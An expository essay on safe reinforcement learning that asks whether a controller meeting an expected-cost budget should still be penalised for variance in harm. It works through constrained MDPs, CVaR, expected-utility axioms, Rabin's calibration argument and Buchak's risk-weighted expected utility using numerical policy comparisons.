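# Risk aversion in safety-critical control: when a safer average is worth less than a smaller spread of harm

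## The choice between two safe policies

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Safe reinforcement learning deals with controllers whose mistakes can injure people or break equipment, such as mobile robots and automated cars. It usually sets a ceiling on the average amount of harm and looks for the best performance under that ceiling. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* that if two policies both stay under the ceiling, this method selects the one with the higher return, even if the harm it causes also has a higher variance. They regard this as a defect, because a safety-critical controller ought to have a low risk of hazardous events, and they built an algorithm to correct it.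 Whether it is a defect, and why, is disputed.

### What the learner has to solve

A *policy* is a rule that determines what a controller does in each situation. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, such as one delivery or one drive across a junction. The *return* is the total reward a policy earns in an episode, which measures how well it does its task. The *episode cost* is the total of safety violations or harm in the same episode, counted separately from return. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for measuring progress towards controllers that respect safety limits while they train. In it, a robot moves about a cluttered floor, and each time step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone, adds one to the cost. The *budget*, d, is the limit on episode cost.

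The standard statement of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of a task in which the present state and the controller's action together fix the probabilities of the next state, and "constrained" adds the limit on cost. In plain words, the learner has to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected episode cost is at most d:

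$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R_\pi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_\pi] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, R is its return, C is its episode cost, and 𝔼 is the probability-weighted average over the episodes the policy could produce.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei called this model the de facto standard for constrained learning and proposed that the field adopt constraints as its main way of stating safety requirements. They kept harm separate from reward because a designer who combines the two has to guess the size of the penalty for harm before training. If the penalty is too small, the controller learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the controller may learn nothing useful. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov reported the second problem in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019). When they raised the collision penalty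 in a driving simulator from 50 to figures such as 1,000, the car often did not attempt its turn or merge.

Ray and colleagues also hold that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A person has to choose the budget, d, that marks this point. Under the formula, if d is 25, a policy with a mean cost of 5 gets no credit over one with a mean cost of 20.

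The limit applies only to the mean cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that its condition on expected cost does not guarantee anything about a single run. A limit on the mean still restricts the extremes somewhat, because episode cost cannot be negative. A policy with a mean cost of 25 can reach a cost of 100 in at most a quarter of its episodes, and a cost of 1,000 in at most one in forty. Within those bounds, the costs can be distributed in any way.

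### Two policies with the same mean cost

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give a numerical example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. The budget is d = 25. A policy has an episode cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and of 100, four times the budget, in the other 10%. Its mean cost is 10, well within budget. Suppose this *high-variance policy* earns a return of 100, while a *low-variance policy* earns a return of 90 and has an episode cost of 6 or 14, equally likely. The mean cost of the low-variance policy is also 10.

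Variance is the average squared distance of the costs from their mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the costs.

- High-variance policy: 0.9 × (0 − 10)² + 0.1 × (100 − 10)² = 900, so the standard deviation is 30.
- Low-variance policy: 0.5 × (6 − 10)² + 0.5 × (14 − 10)² = 16, so the standard deviation is 4.

Neither figure appears in the learner's problem. Both policies satisfy the constraint, so the learner chooses the one with the higher return, 100 rather than 90.

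Many training algorithms enforce the constraint with a Lagrangian method, which also favours the high-variance policy. The learner maximises 𝔼[R] − λ(𝔼[C] − d), where λ is a weight on cost that the algorithm raises while the mean cost is over the budget d and lowers while it is under. Both policies are 15 under budget, so the high-variance policy scores 100 + 15λ and the low-variance policy 90 + 15λ, a gap of 10 for every λ. As Tetteh and Fleming observe, the update depends only on the mean, so it treats two policies with the same mean cost as equally safe.

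### Measuring the tail

The *tail* is the rare, high-cost end of the distribution of episode costs. Researchers who want it to count often replace the mean in the constraint with *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the mean of the worst share α of outcomes. CVaR 0.1 is thus the mean of the worst 10% of episodes. If q(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q(u)\,du$$

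Every episode in the worst tenth has a cost of 100 under the high-variance policy and 14 under the low-variance policy, so their CVaR 0.1 values are 100 and 14. A budget of 25 on CVaR 0.1 therefore excludes the high-variance policy and admits the low-variance one, whose return is 10 units lower.

Whether the high-variance policy meets the budget depends on α. When α is 1, CVaR equals the mean, so Yang and colleagues treat the expected-cost rule as the *risk-neutral* end of a scale, meaning that it ranks options by expected value alone. For any α from 0.1 to 1, the high-variance policy has a CVaR of 10/α. It would therefore meet the budget of 25 if a designer applied that budget to the worst 40% of episodes instead of the worst 10%.

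Papers differ in how they label the measure. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), which presents a practical way to minimise it for investment portfolios, labels it by confidence level, so 0.90 refers to the worst 10%. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the same convention.

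A common shorthand for CVaR, the average of all costs at or above the threshold that cuts off the worst share, ranks these two policies in the wrong order. The high-variance policy's threshold is 0 because 90% of its episodes cost 0. Every episode is therefore at or above the threshold, and the shorthand gives 10, which is less than the low-variance policy's 14. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided the problem by assuming that losses vary continuously, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* later extended the theory to distributions where a single loss value, such as 0 here, can have positive probability. The integral above gives the right answer in both cases.

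The two policies are fictional, but a low mean cost can also hide a heavy tail in real training runs. On a simulated navigation task with a cost budget of 25, Tetteh and Fleming tested policies from a standard expected-cost method and found a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR 0.1 of 139. These policies had a mean return of only 2.9, while several other methods reached returns of about 25 but went over budget, with mean costs of around 50. The result supports the example's hidden tail but not its high return.

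### Three versions of the choice

Yang and colleagues say only that both policies are within budget. They leave open which of them does more harm on average, and the choice looks quite different depending on the answer. Suppose that the low-variance policy stays as it is and only the frequency of the high-variance policy's bad episodes changes:

| Policy | Episodes that cost 100 | Mean cost | Standard deviation | CVaR 0.1 |
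|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-variance (cost 6 or 14) | none | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| High-variance, equal expected harm | 10% | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| High-variance, lower expected harm | 8% | 8 | 27 | 80 |
| High-variance, higher expected harm | 20% | 20 | 40 | 100 |

With returns of 100 and 90 and a budget of 25 on the mean, the expected-cost rule selects the high-variance policy every time.

When expected harm is equal, the two policies should do the same total harm over many episodes. Anyone who objects to the high-variance policy on safety grounds must then either object to how the harm is distributed across episodes or doubt the figures. Equal expected harm is therefore the clearest case for seeing what a person thinks about risk.

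When the high-variance policy has higher expected harm, even a risk-neutral critic can object to it, because it does twice the harm of the alternative for a modest gain in return. The policy is allowed because cost below the budget is assumed not to matter. A designer could exclude it by lowering the budget on the mean to 15, without looking at the tail. Such an example is therefore weak evidence for a tail constraint.

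Risk aversion is hardest to defend when the high-variance policy has lower expected harm. Here, that policy does about 8,000 units of harm over 1,000 episodes, while the low-variance policy does about 10,000. Choosing the low-variance policy means accepting about 2,000 more units of harm, and a lower return, in exchange for a narrower spread. Zhang and Sjölund (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization*, object that learners guided by expected cost prefer a lower cost with higher variance to a slightly higher cost with much lower variance. If the budget for mean harm were 9 units per episode, the expected-cost rule would even forbid the low-variance policy. A preference for narrow spreads that is only strong enough to break ties would settle the case of equal expected harm, but here the risk-averse need an argument that can outweigh the additional harm.

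### Chance, ignorance and two kinds of variance

All these figures are based on the assumption that the probabilities are known. If they are, the high-variance policy has a one-in-ten chance of a severe episode just as a fair die has a one-in-six chance of a six, and further study would not change it. Yang and colleagues attribute the spread of costs to this randomness in the environment and the policy itself, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty can also come from not knowing the system well enough. A designer who has seen ten severe episodes in a hundred tests has only an estimate of the true share, and more testing would improve it. Tang and colleagues make the same distinction between "inherent" and "parametric" uncertainty.

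*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee that involves both chance and uncertainty about what was learned. The guarantee limits the expected cost, which is averaged over chance variation in starting states and disturbances. It holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, for a small δ, and this probability concerns whether the learner, working from limited data, has chosen policies that meet the limit. A policy could satisfy such a guarantee with near certainty and still have a severe episode one time in ten, because more confidence about the average cost does not reduce how much the cost varies between episodes.

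Variance in safety cost is also easy to confuse with variance in return. Three years before Yang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues made much the same observation about return, that standard reinforcement learning selects a high-variance policy over a low-variance one if its expected return is higher. In their simulator, a collision scored −50 and a completed manoeuvre scored more the sooner the car finished, so the spread of total return reflected slow merges as well as crashes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a limit on the variance of return as a separate way of stating a safety constraint.

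Ray and colleagues reject safety measures based only on return because such measures do not separate doing the task well from doing it safely. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) adds that a policy with a small variance in return can still carry a large risk. A delivery robot might earn the same sum every day yet injure somebody on one day in ten, while another robot's earnings vary with the number of orders but it never hurts anyone. In the choice between the high-variance and low-variance policies, "variance" means variance in episode cost.

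### Four positions

People who judge policies by expected harm see no safety reason to give up 10 units of return when both policies do the same harm on average. Defenders of *pure risk aversion* think it reasonable to accept a lower expected value to avoid bad outcomes, even when each unit of harm counts the same and the probabilities are known. Those who worry about *model error*, a difference between the probabilities a designer assumes and the true ones, favour the low-variance policy because the high-variance policy could be far more harmful than it appears if the designer underestimates how often rare, severe episodes occur. Others focus on the person who is harmed, and ask whether a gain in return, or smaller burdens on other people, can justify leaving one person to suffer 100 units of harm.

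## The case for judging policies by expected harm

A designer who picks the low-variance policy gives up about 10,000 units of return over 1,000 episodes without reducing average harm. People who judge policies by expected harm see this as a pure loss.

They reach the same verdict for a policy that will run only once, because they base their argument on *expected utility* theory. The theory holds that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (how to pursue one's ends) and lists risk aversion among the four main challenges to it.

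### Four axioms

In 1947 John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, based the theory on conditions that a person's preferences between gambles should meet. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply the conditions to reinforcement learning, where a gamble is a set of possible episodes with a probability for each:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
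- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds, whatever C is.

A person ranks gambles by the average of some utility function if and only if their preferences meet all four conditions.

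Critics question completeness because a designer may have no view on how much return an injury is worth, but the argument here depends mainly on independence. Cox and Sadiraj explain in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* that independence makes expected utility linear in probabilities, so a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 100 counts a tenth as much as a certain cost of 100. Bowling and colleagues give the example that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical coin that gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The chocolate is the same either way, so it shouldn't affect your choice. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares the axiom to a cancellation law in algebra.

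A ranking by CVaR breaks this rule. The version of the high-variance policy that does less harm on average has a cost of 100 in 8% of episodes. Its CVaR 0.1 is 80, against 14 for the low-variance policy, so a designer who ranks policies by CVaR 0.1 prefers the low-variance one. Suppose that the robot runs one episode on one day in ten and stands idle at no cost on the other nine, and that the designer compares costs per day. A severe episode then happens on only 0.8% of days, so the mean of the worst 10% of days is 8. For the low-variance policy, the worst 10% of days are its working days, and their mean is 10. The designer now prefers the high-variance policy. Adding the idle days has reversed the ranking, even though they are the same under both policies and the working days have not changed.

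A reversal like this can cost the designer money. Suppose the low-variance policy is already installed and nobody knows yet whether tomorrow will be a working day. The designer compares the policies over all days and pays a small fee to install the high-variance one. If work then comes in, the designer compares them for a working day and pays again to switch back, so two fees have bought the policy that was already installed. If no work comes in, the designer has paid one fee for nothing. Philosophers call a person who can be exploited like this a money pump, and *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post, presents this threat as part of the standard argument for expected utility. The designer could avoid the loss by committing to one policy in advance, but would then have to run the high-variance policy on working days despite thinking it worse.

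The axioms don't specify the utilities. To justify using expected harm, a designer must also assume that every unit of harm counts the same, whether it is the first in an episode or the hundredth. If a unit of harm is as bad as losing λ units of return, the high-variance policy is worth 100 − 10λ and the low-variance policy 90 − 10λ. The high-variance policy is therefore better for every λ, because the two have the same expected harm and it has the higher return.

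### When large harms are disproportionately bad

Expected utility theory allows for caution. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* gives the example of a person who prefers a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300, even though the gamble is worth £150 on average. This choice is consistent with the theory if the first £100 adds more to the person's utility than the next £200 would. Each further pound is then worth less than the one before, which economists call decreasing marginal utility.

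The equivalent for harm is that each further unit is worse than the one before. This is often plausible, because episode cost is usually a rough count. If it records the time steps a robot spends in a danger zone, a hundred consecutive steps could easily do more than ten times the damage of ten. Averaging the raw count would then understate how bad the severe episodes are.

Suppose that the harm of an episode, measured in lost return, is k times the square of its cost. The mean squared cost of the high-variance policy is 0.1 × 100² = 1,000. For the low-variance policy it is 0.5 × 6² + 0.5 × 14² = 116. The low-variance policy is better when

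$$90 - 116k > 100 - 1000k, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad k > \frac{10}{884} \approx 0.0113$$

At that value of k, a severe episode is as bad as losing 113 units of return, which is more than the high-variance policy earns in an episode. An episode with a harm of 14 is as bad as losing about 2 units. k has to exceed 0.0146 if the high-variance policy has a severe episode only 8% of the time, but only 0.0053 if it has one 20% of the time.

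Mean squared cost is the variance plus the square of the mean, so under this penalty the two policies differ in expected harm only because their variances differ. Someone who judges policies by expected harm can therefore care about variance, but only because it affects how much harm to expect.

The square is just one possible shape. Let h(c) be the harm of an episode with cost c, again in lost return, with h(0) = 0. The low-variance policy is better whenever

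$$h(100) > 100 + 5\,[h(6) + h(14)]$$

Even if episodes that cost 6 or 14 are harmless, a severe episode has to be worse than losing 100 units of return. Injury records and repair bills can help show whether it is. The dispute is then about how bad large harms are, and two people could settle it without agreeing about risk.

Sometimes the answer will favour the high-variance policy. Under the squared penalty, the hundredth unit of cost in an episode adds 199 times as much harm as the first. If each unit is an equally serious injury to a different person, it is hard to see why the hundredth injury should count so much more than the first.

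### Two meanings of utility

Some people who agree that every unit of harm counts the same would still choose the low-variance policy. Whether expected utility theory forbids this depends on what "utility" means. On the reading Thoma calls substantive, utility measures how good an outcome is, or how well it meets the decision-maker's goals. On the formal reading, popular among economists, utility is whatever function reproduces the person's preferences, provided those preferences satisfy the theory's axioms.

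A designer might think a cost of 100 is exactly ten times as bad as a cost of 10 and still choose the low-variance policy. On the formal reading, an economist can represent this choice with a squared penalty. With k = 0.02, the high-variance policy scores 80 and the low-variance policy scores about 88. The function only summarises what the designer would choose, so the economist is not claiming that a cost of 100 is a hundred times as bad as a cost of 10. As long as the designer's other choices fit the same function, the designer is purely risk-averse and breaks no axiom.

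On the substantive reading, the utility function must match the designer's judgement of harm. The penalty is then proportional to cost, so the high-variance policy is 10 units ahead whatever the penalty rate, and choosing the low-variance policy is a mistake. Decreasing marginal utility can still justify caution, but only if it reflects how bad the outcomes are.

Only the substantive reading rules out pure risk aversion, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not establish that reading. They proved that a person with consistent preferences maximises the average of some function, but not that this function measures harm. The case for expected harm therefore needs an argument beyond the axioms. Its defenders can argue that the measure of harm should include everything bad about a severe episode, and that a designer who has done this and then adds a penalty for risk is counting the same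 harm twice. Defenders of pure risk aversion deny this because they think the spread of possible outcomes matters in its own right. They often reject the independence axiom as well, citing choices like those described by the economist Maurice Allais.

The usual order of work in machine learning supports the substantive reading. As Thoma describes it, designers first write an objective function that states the system's goals and how to trade them off. For a self-driving car, the goals might be arriving quickly, saving fuel and avoiding accidents. The designers then program or train the system to maximise the function's average value. If the function measures harm accurately, the controller will be risk-neutral about harm, whether or not the designers want that. To get pure risk aversion from the same procedure, they would have to overstate how bad the severe episodes are.

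### Caution over small stakes

A designer who explains caution by the shape of the harm function is also committed to other choices, some of which can be absurd. Rabin proved this for money in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000). Under expected utility theory, people avoid monetary risks only because an extra unit of money is worth less to them the richer they are. His theorem shows that if this effect is strong enough to explain caution over modest stakes, it implies extreme caution over large ones.

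Cox and Sadiraj consider a person who, at any level of wealth above 100, turns down an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110. The 110 this person could gain must then be worth no more to them than the 100 they could lose. Because money is worth less as wealth grows, one more unit is worth at most 100/110 as much to them when they are 110 richer as when they are 100 poorer. Those two levels of wealth are 210 apart, so every extra 210 of wealth cuts the value of one more unit by at least one eleventh.

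These cuts compound. If one more unit is worth 1 at the person's present wealth, the next 210 units are worth at most 210, the 210 after those at most 10/11 of that, and so on, so even an unlimited gain is worth no more than 210 × 11 = 2,310. The value of a unit rises by at least a tenth with every 210 lost, so a loss of 1,680, or eight such steps, takes away more than 2,310. A person who turns down the small gamble at every level of wealth must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 1,680 or gaining any sum, however large.

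The same reasoning works for harm. Suppose that a designer always refuses an even chance of 10 more units of harm or 11 fewer, however much harm there is already, and explains this by saying that each added unit is worse than the last. The next unit must then become at least 10% worse with every 21 units of harm. After 2,100 units, one more would have to be nearly 14,000 times as bad as the first, which nobody believes if a unit is a bruise. Such a penalty grows exponentially, and the argument from model error gives a separate justification for that form.

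This result does not apply to the squared penalty, because that penalty does not lead to a refusal at every level. Once cost passes about 110, taking the chance of 10 more or 11 fewer lowers the expected penalty. A designer can therefore use the way harm grows with cost to justify rejecting episodes that cost 100, but not to justify an aversion to every small spread at every level of harm.

The main reply to Rabin is that the axioms leave open what the prizes are. Cox and Sadiraj accept that the absurd conclusion follows if the prizes are levels of total wealth, but they show that it need not follow if the prizes are gains and losses counted from zero. In their example, a person with a particular utility function for income would accept an even chance of losing 100 only if the possible gain were at least about 149, and so turns down a gain of 110. The same person would accept an even chance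 of losing 1,680 or gaining 3,412, which is reasonable.

A drawback of this reply is that someone who values changes can judge the same final position differently depending on where they started. Many economists regard that as a departure from expected utility theory rather than a version of it. Switching to a rival theory may not help, since Cox and Sadiraj show that a different pattern of small-stakes caution causes the same problem for other theories, including prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* also extends arguments similar to Rabin's to many of the alternatives.

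Safe reinforcement learning normally counts harm the way we count income, starting from zero in each episode. A squared penalty on episode cost therefore depends on where one episode ends and the next begins. If a designer divides an episode with a cost of 100 into ten episodes with a cost of 10 each, the sum of the squared costs falls from 10,000 to 1,000, even though the robot has done the same things. The penalty makes sense only if harm is worse when it is concentrated in one episode, for example because the same person suffers all of it.

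### Testing the budget by the same standard

The argument so far supports ranking policies by expected harm. It does not support merely limiting expected harm, because a limit gives no weight to harm below it. Such a limit therefore allows even the version of the high-variance policy that does twice the harm of the alternative.

The saturation point that Ray and colleagues describe may exist for a single episode, but it is much less convincing for a mean, because a mean of 25 can come from a mix of harmless and very harmful episodes.

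A learner can even produce such a mean by choosing at random. Suppose a robot has a careful mode with a return of 80 and a cost of 0, and a reckless mode with a return of 120 and a cost of 100. The reckless mode alone exceeds a budget of 25 on mean cost. But if the robot chooses at random, using the careful mode three times in four and the reckless mode once in four, the mean cost is exactly 25 and the mean return is 90, the best the budget allows. This policy is designed to have a cost of four times the budget in one episode out of four.

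This is a general feature of such budgets. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. A controller that starts on the right earns +1 on both the main reward and a second reward, whose average must not fall below 0. A controller that starts on the left can stay there and earn nothing, or move right and earn +1 on the main reward but −1 on the second. If three-quarters of runs start on the left, the best permitted policy moves right in a third of those runs and stays put in the rest. Its average main reward is 0.5, twice that of the best permitted policy that does not randomise. The policy can make these harmful moves because the runs that start on the right produce a surplus on the second reward that offsets them.

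Szepesvári adds that random choice is hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where people expect decisions to be accountable and explainable. Expected utility theory never requires random choice, because the utility of a random mixture is an average of the utilities of its parts and so cannot exceed that of the best part.

Bowling and colleagues show that a constraint on expected cost can violate both independence and continuity. A budget of 25 is enough to show the violation of independence. A policy with a return of 90 and a mean cost of 10 beats one with a return of 120 and a mean cost of 40, because the second is over budget. If the robot instead stands idle half the time under either policy, with no return and no cost, the averages fall to 45 and 5 for the first policy and 60 and 20 for the second. Both are then within budget, so the preference reverses in favor of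 the more harmful policy.

Continuity fails because the limit on mean harm is a sharp cutoff. Suppose the limit is 25, and one policy earns a reward of 100 with a mean harm of exactly 25, while another earns 90 with a mean harm of 10. The first ranks higher under the rule. But if the designer adds even a one-in-a-million chance of switching to something more harmful, the mean harm rises just above 25 and the rule excludes the mixture. No probability of switching makes the mixture exactly as good as the second policy.

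The fix is to drop the harm budget and maximise 𝔼[R] − λ𝔼[C], where λ is a fixed penalty for each unit of harm. In the example with two modes, the reckless mode then scores 120 − 100λ and the careful mode scores 80. The careful mode is better if λ is above 0.4, and the reckless mode is better if λ is below 0.4. At 0.4, both modes and every mixture of them tie.

That tie also explains why a fixed weight on harm cannot reproduce the policy that is best under the budget. In a Lagrangian method, this weight is the conversion rate between harm and return. Szepesvári shows that training an ordinary learner with the right weight fails whenever the budget requires a random mixture, because many policies tie at that weight and some of them break the budget. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove for a wider class of problems, which includes constrained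 ones, that no reward function that stays the same over time can express them. By the standard of expected utility, these results reveal a fault in the budget, though researchers can also read them as a limit on what rewards can express.

Giving harm a fixed weight λ also produces a sensible answer in each version of the choice between the high-variance and low-variance policies. When they do equal harm, the policy with the higher return is better. When the high-variance policy does less harm, it is better at any weight. When its mean harm is 20, its value is 100 − 20λ and the low-variance policy's is 90 − 10λ, so the low-variance policy is better if a unit of harm counts for more than one unit of return. The designer doesn't have to look at the tail of the harm distribution in any of these cases.

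A fixed penalty is also easy to implement, because reinforcement learning adds up rewards one step at a time. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that the four axioms alone do not lead to a plain sum of rewards. A plain sum requires a stronger condition, which Bowling and colleagues state as additivity. Under additivity, what has already happened in an episode must not change which continuation is preferred or how strongly it is preferred, as measured by the gambles a person would accept to get it. A fixed penalty meets this condition because every unsafe step subtracts the same amount, λ. With a squared penalty, the amount subtracted for the next unsafe step depends on how many came before, so the condition fails and the controller has to keep a running count.

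The difficulty is choosing λ, and Ray and colleagues prefer budgets because they avoid this guess. Szepesvári likewise thinks that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives. With a budget, the designer does not have to choose λ, but the learner still trades harm against return at some rate. In the two-mode example, a budget of 25 produces a rate of 0.4, so a severe episode counts as no worse than losing 40 units of return. The designer may never have considered whether that trade-off is acceptable.

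## The case for aversion to risk itself

A designer who puts a fixed weight on harm and maximises the average doesn't have to consider the tail separately. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may still care about it. Expected utility theory evaluates a gamble using only how good and how likely each outcome is. Buchak thinks you also have to decide how much the worse outcomes should count against the better ones.

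### The Allais choices

Buchak's best-known evidence is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and four gambles pay as follows:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

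Many people prefer A to B and also prefer C to D. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, describe the usual reasoning. A guarantees a million, and people won't accept even a 1% risk of losing it for a 10% chance of five million. With C and D, they will probably get nothing whichever they choose, so they accept an extra 1% risk of getting nothing for a chance at the bigger prize.

No set of utilities fits both preferences. If u₀, u₁ and u₅ are the utilities of nothing, one million and five million, then preferring A to B requires 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, and preferring C to D requires the opposite. A and B pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to D and B is identical to C. Anyone who ignores what two gambles have in common, as independence requires, is therefore making the same choice twice. (Philosophers call this version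 of independence the sure-thing principle.)

Rachael Briggs, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, listed three possible responses: reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the prizes until the theory fits. Buchak rejects the theory, arguing that the shared tickets matter because they determine how bad the worst case is. The worst case with A is a million dollars, whereas C and D have the same worst case. A person who cares especially about the worst case has a consistent reason for both choices.

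There is some evidence that people reason like this. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) cites two experiments from 1968 in which MacCrimmon asked people to choose and then to say which of two prepared arguments was more logical. About 40% made the Allais choices in each experiment. In one, 80% preferred the argument for those choices, and in the other, where the wording was less numerical, 50% did.

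The philosopher James Joyce instead attributes the Allais choices to overvaluing losses and letting the wording of a problem decide what counts as a loss, habits that he and Buchak both consider irrational. In a study of health outcomes by Oliver (2003), only seven people with Allais-type preferences gave reasons for both choices. Two reasoned as Buchak would expect, two as Joyce would, and three combined both kinds of reasoning. Seven people are far too few to settle the matter, and even a large majority would show only that the reasoning is common.

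### Weighting each improvement

Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. To apply it to the two policies, let the utility of an episode be its return minus its cost, so that a unit of harm cancels a unit of return. The high-variance policy then scores 100 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The low-variance policy scores 84 or 76, equally likely. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start with the utility of the worst outcome.
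2. Move to the next outcome up and find how much better it is.
3. Multiply that improvement by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well.
4. Repeat for each better outcome and add everything up.

If the utilities from worst to best are u₁ to uₙ, the formula is

$$\mathrm{REU} = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(U \ge u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

The function r expresses a person's attitude to risk. It starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. When r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. When r is convex (its graph curves upwards), an uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) calls a person with a convex r risk-avoidant.

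The high-variance policy scores 0 + 100 × r(0.9), and the low-variance policy scores 76 + 8 × r(0.5).

| r(p) | High-variance policy | Low-variance policy |
|---|---|---|
| p | 90 | 80 |
| p² | 81 | 78 |
| p³ | 72.9 | 77 |

The low-variance policy ranks higher only when the exponent is above about 2.4. Buchak's standard example, p², therefore ranks it lower, although it does produce the Allais choices. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, A scores 1 against 0.9901 for B, and C scores 0.02 against 0.0121 for D.

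This calculation also shows why a designer who measures harm fully and then penalises risk is not counting the same harm twice: the harm in a severe episode is 100 under every version of r. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) explains that the risk function describes how far a person will accept a worse result in the bad cases in exchange for a better one in the good cases. It does not measure risk as an additional harm. Averaging is one way to make that trade, and she sees no reason to privilege it.

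### Conditional value at risk as a special case

Ranking policies by CVaR amounts to choosing a particular r. It is zero up to 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1:

$$r(p) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{p-(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right)$$

For CVaR 0.1, both r(0.9) and r(0.5) are zero, so each policy's score is its return minus its CVaR 0.1 cost. The high-variance policy scores 100 − 100 = 0, and the low-variance policy scores 90 − 14 = 76.

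Ranking policies by CVaR 0.1 is severe because it gives no weight to improvements confined to the best 90% of episodes. The high-variance policy would still score 0 if its good episodes were worth 1,000 each. A designer who ranks policies this way needs a reason to disregard those episodes. Maximising average return, with CVaR 0.1 used only as a limit, avoids this problem.

Many risk measures lie between the mean and the worst case. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone recommend a family of measures for robots that includes both extremes, based on six axioms. They cite a theorem that every member of the family is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α. The function p² belongs to the family because it averages CVaR over all values of α, with weights proportional to α.

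The shape of r matters a good deal because a designer's r also applies to other gambles. Thoma and Weisberg call p² "already pretty extreme", since a person who uses it turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. Favouring the low-variance policy takes an exponent of 2.4, and a person with that exponent would need a possible gain of about $430 to accept the same risk of losing $100.

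A mixture of the mean and CVaR 0.1 can favor the low-variance policy with much less risk aversion. With a weight of 88% on the mean and 12% on CVaR 0.1, the high-variance policy scores 79.2 and the low-variance policy 79.5. A person who used these weights would accept an even chance of losing 100 if the possible gain were more than about 127, which is cautious but not strange. The mixture gives extra weight only to the worst 10% of outcomes, where the two policies differ most.

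When only 8% of the high-variance policy's episodes are severe, it does less harm on average, and the low-variance policy scores higher only if CVaR 0.1 gets a weight above about 18%. That weight still reflects moderate risk aversion, so pure risk aversion can favour the policy that does more harm on average. When 20% of episodes are severe, both policies have an expected utility of 80, and any risk aversion favours the low-variance policy.

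Buchak's approach also handles Rabin's problem about small stakes better. The person with the 88–12 mixture refuses an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110, but would risk losing 1,680 for an equal chance of gaining more than about 2,140, because caution grows in proportion to the stakes. This works for a gamble considered alone, but it does not fully solve the problem, since versions of Rabin's argument also apply to many rival theories.

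### Where the outcomes end

Some critics think Buchak has only shown that people describe outcomes too crudely. A million dollars won safely may be a different prize from a million won by luck, and expected utility theory could give the two different values. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, credits Richard Pettigrew with a version of this reply that works mathematically. He defines each outcome's new utility as its contribution to the risk-weighted score divided by the outcome's probability.

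These new utilities can rank outcomes strangely. Under p², the low-variance policy scores 0.75 × 76 + 0.25 × 84 = 78, so Pettigrew's method gives the worse episode a value of 114 and the better one 42. If the designer measures utility from 76 instead of 0, the values become 0 and 4, and the better episode gets the higher value. The choice of zero is arbitrary and changes none of the designer's preferences between policies. Buchak makes this point with her own example and concludes that the new utility muddles attitudes to outcomes with attitudes to risk. That counts against Pettigrew's version if utility is meant to measure harm, but not if it only summarises choices.

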